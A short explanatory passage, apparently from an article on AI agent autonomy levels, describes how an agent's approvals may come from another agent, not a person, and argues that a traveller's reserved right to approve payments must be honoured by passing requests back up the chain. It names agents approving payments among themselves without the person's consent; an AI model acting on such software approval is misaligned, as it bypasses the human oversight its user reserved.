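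An agent's level of autonomy can also hide whether a person is approving its actions. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, an agent's "user" may be another AI agent, so an agent at level 4 might get all its approvals from software. If the traveller reserved the right to approve every payment, a confirmation from her own agent to a subagent should not count as hers. The agents have to pass the payment request back up the chain to her.
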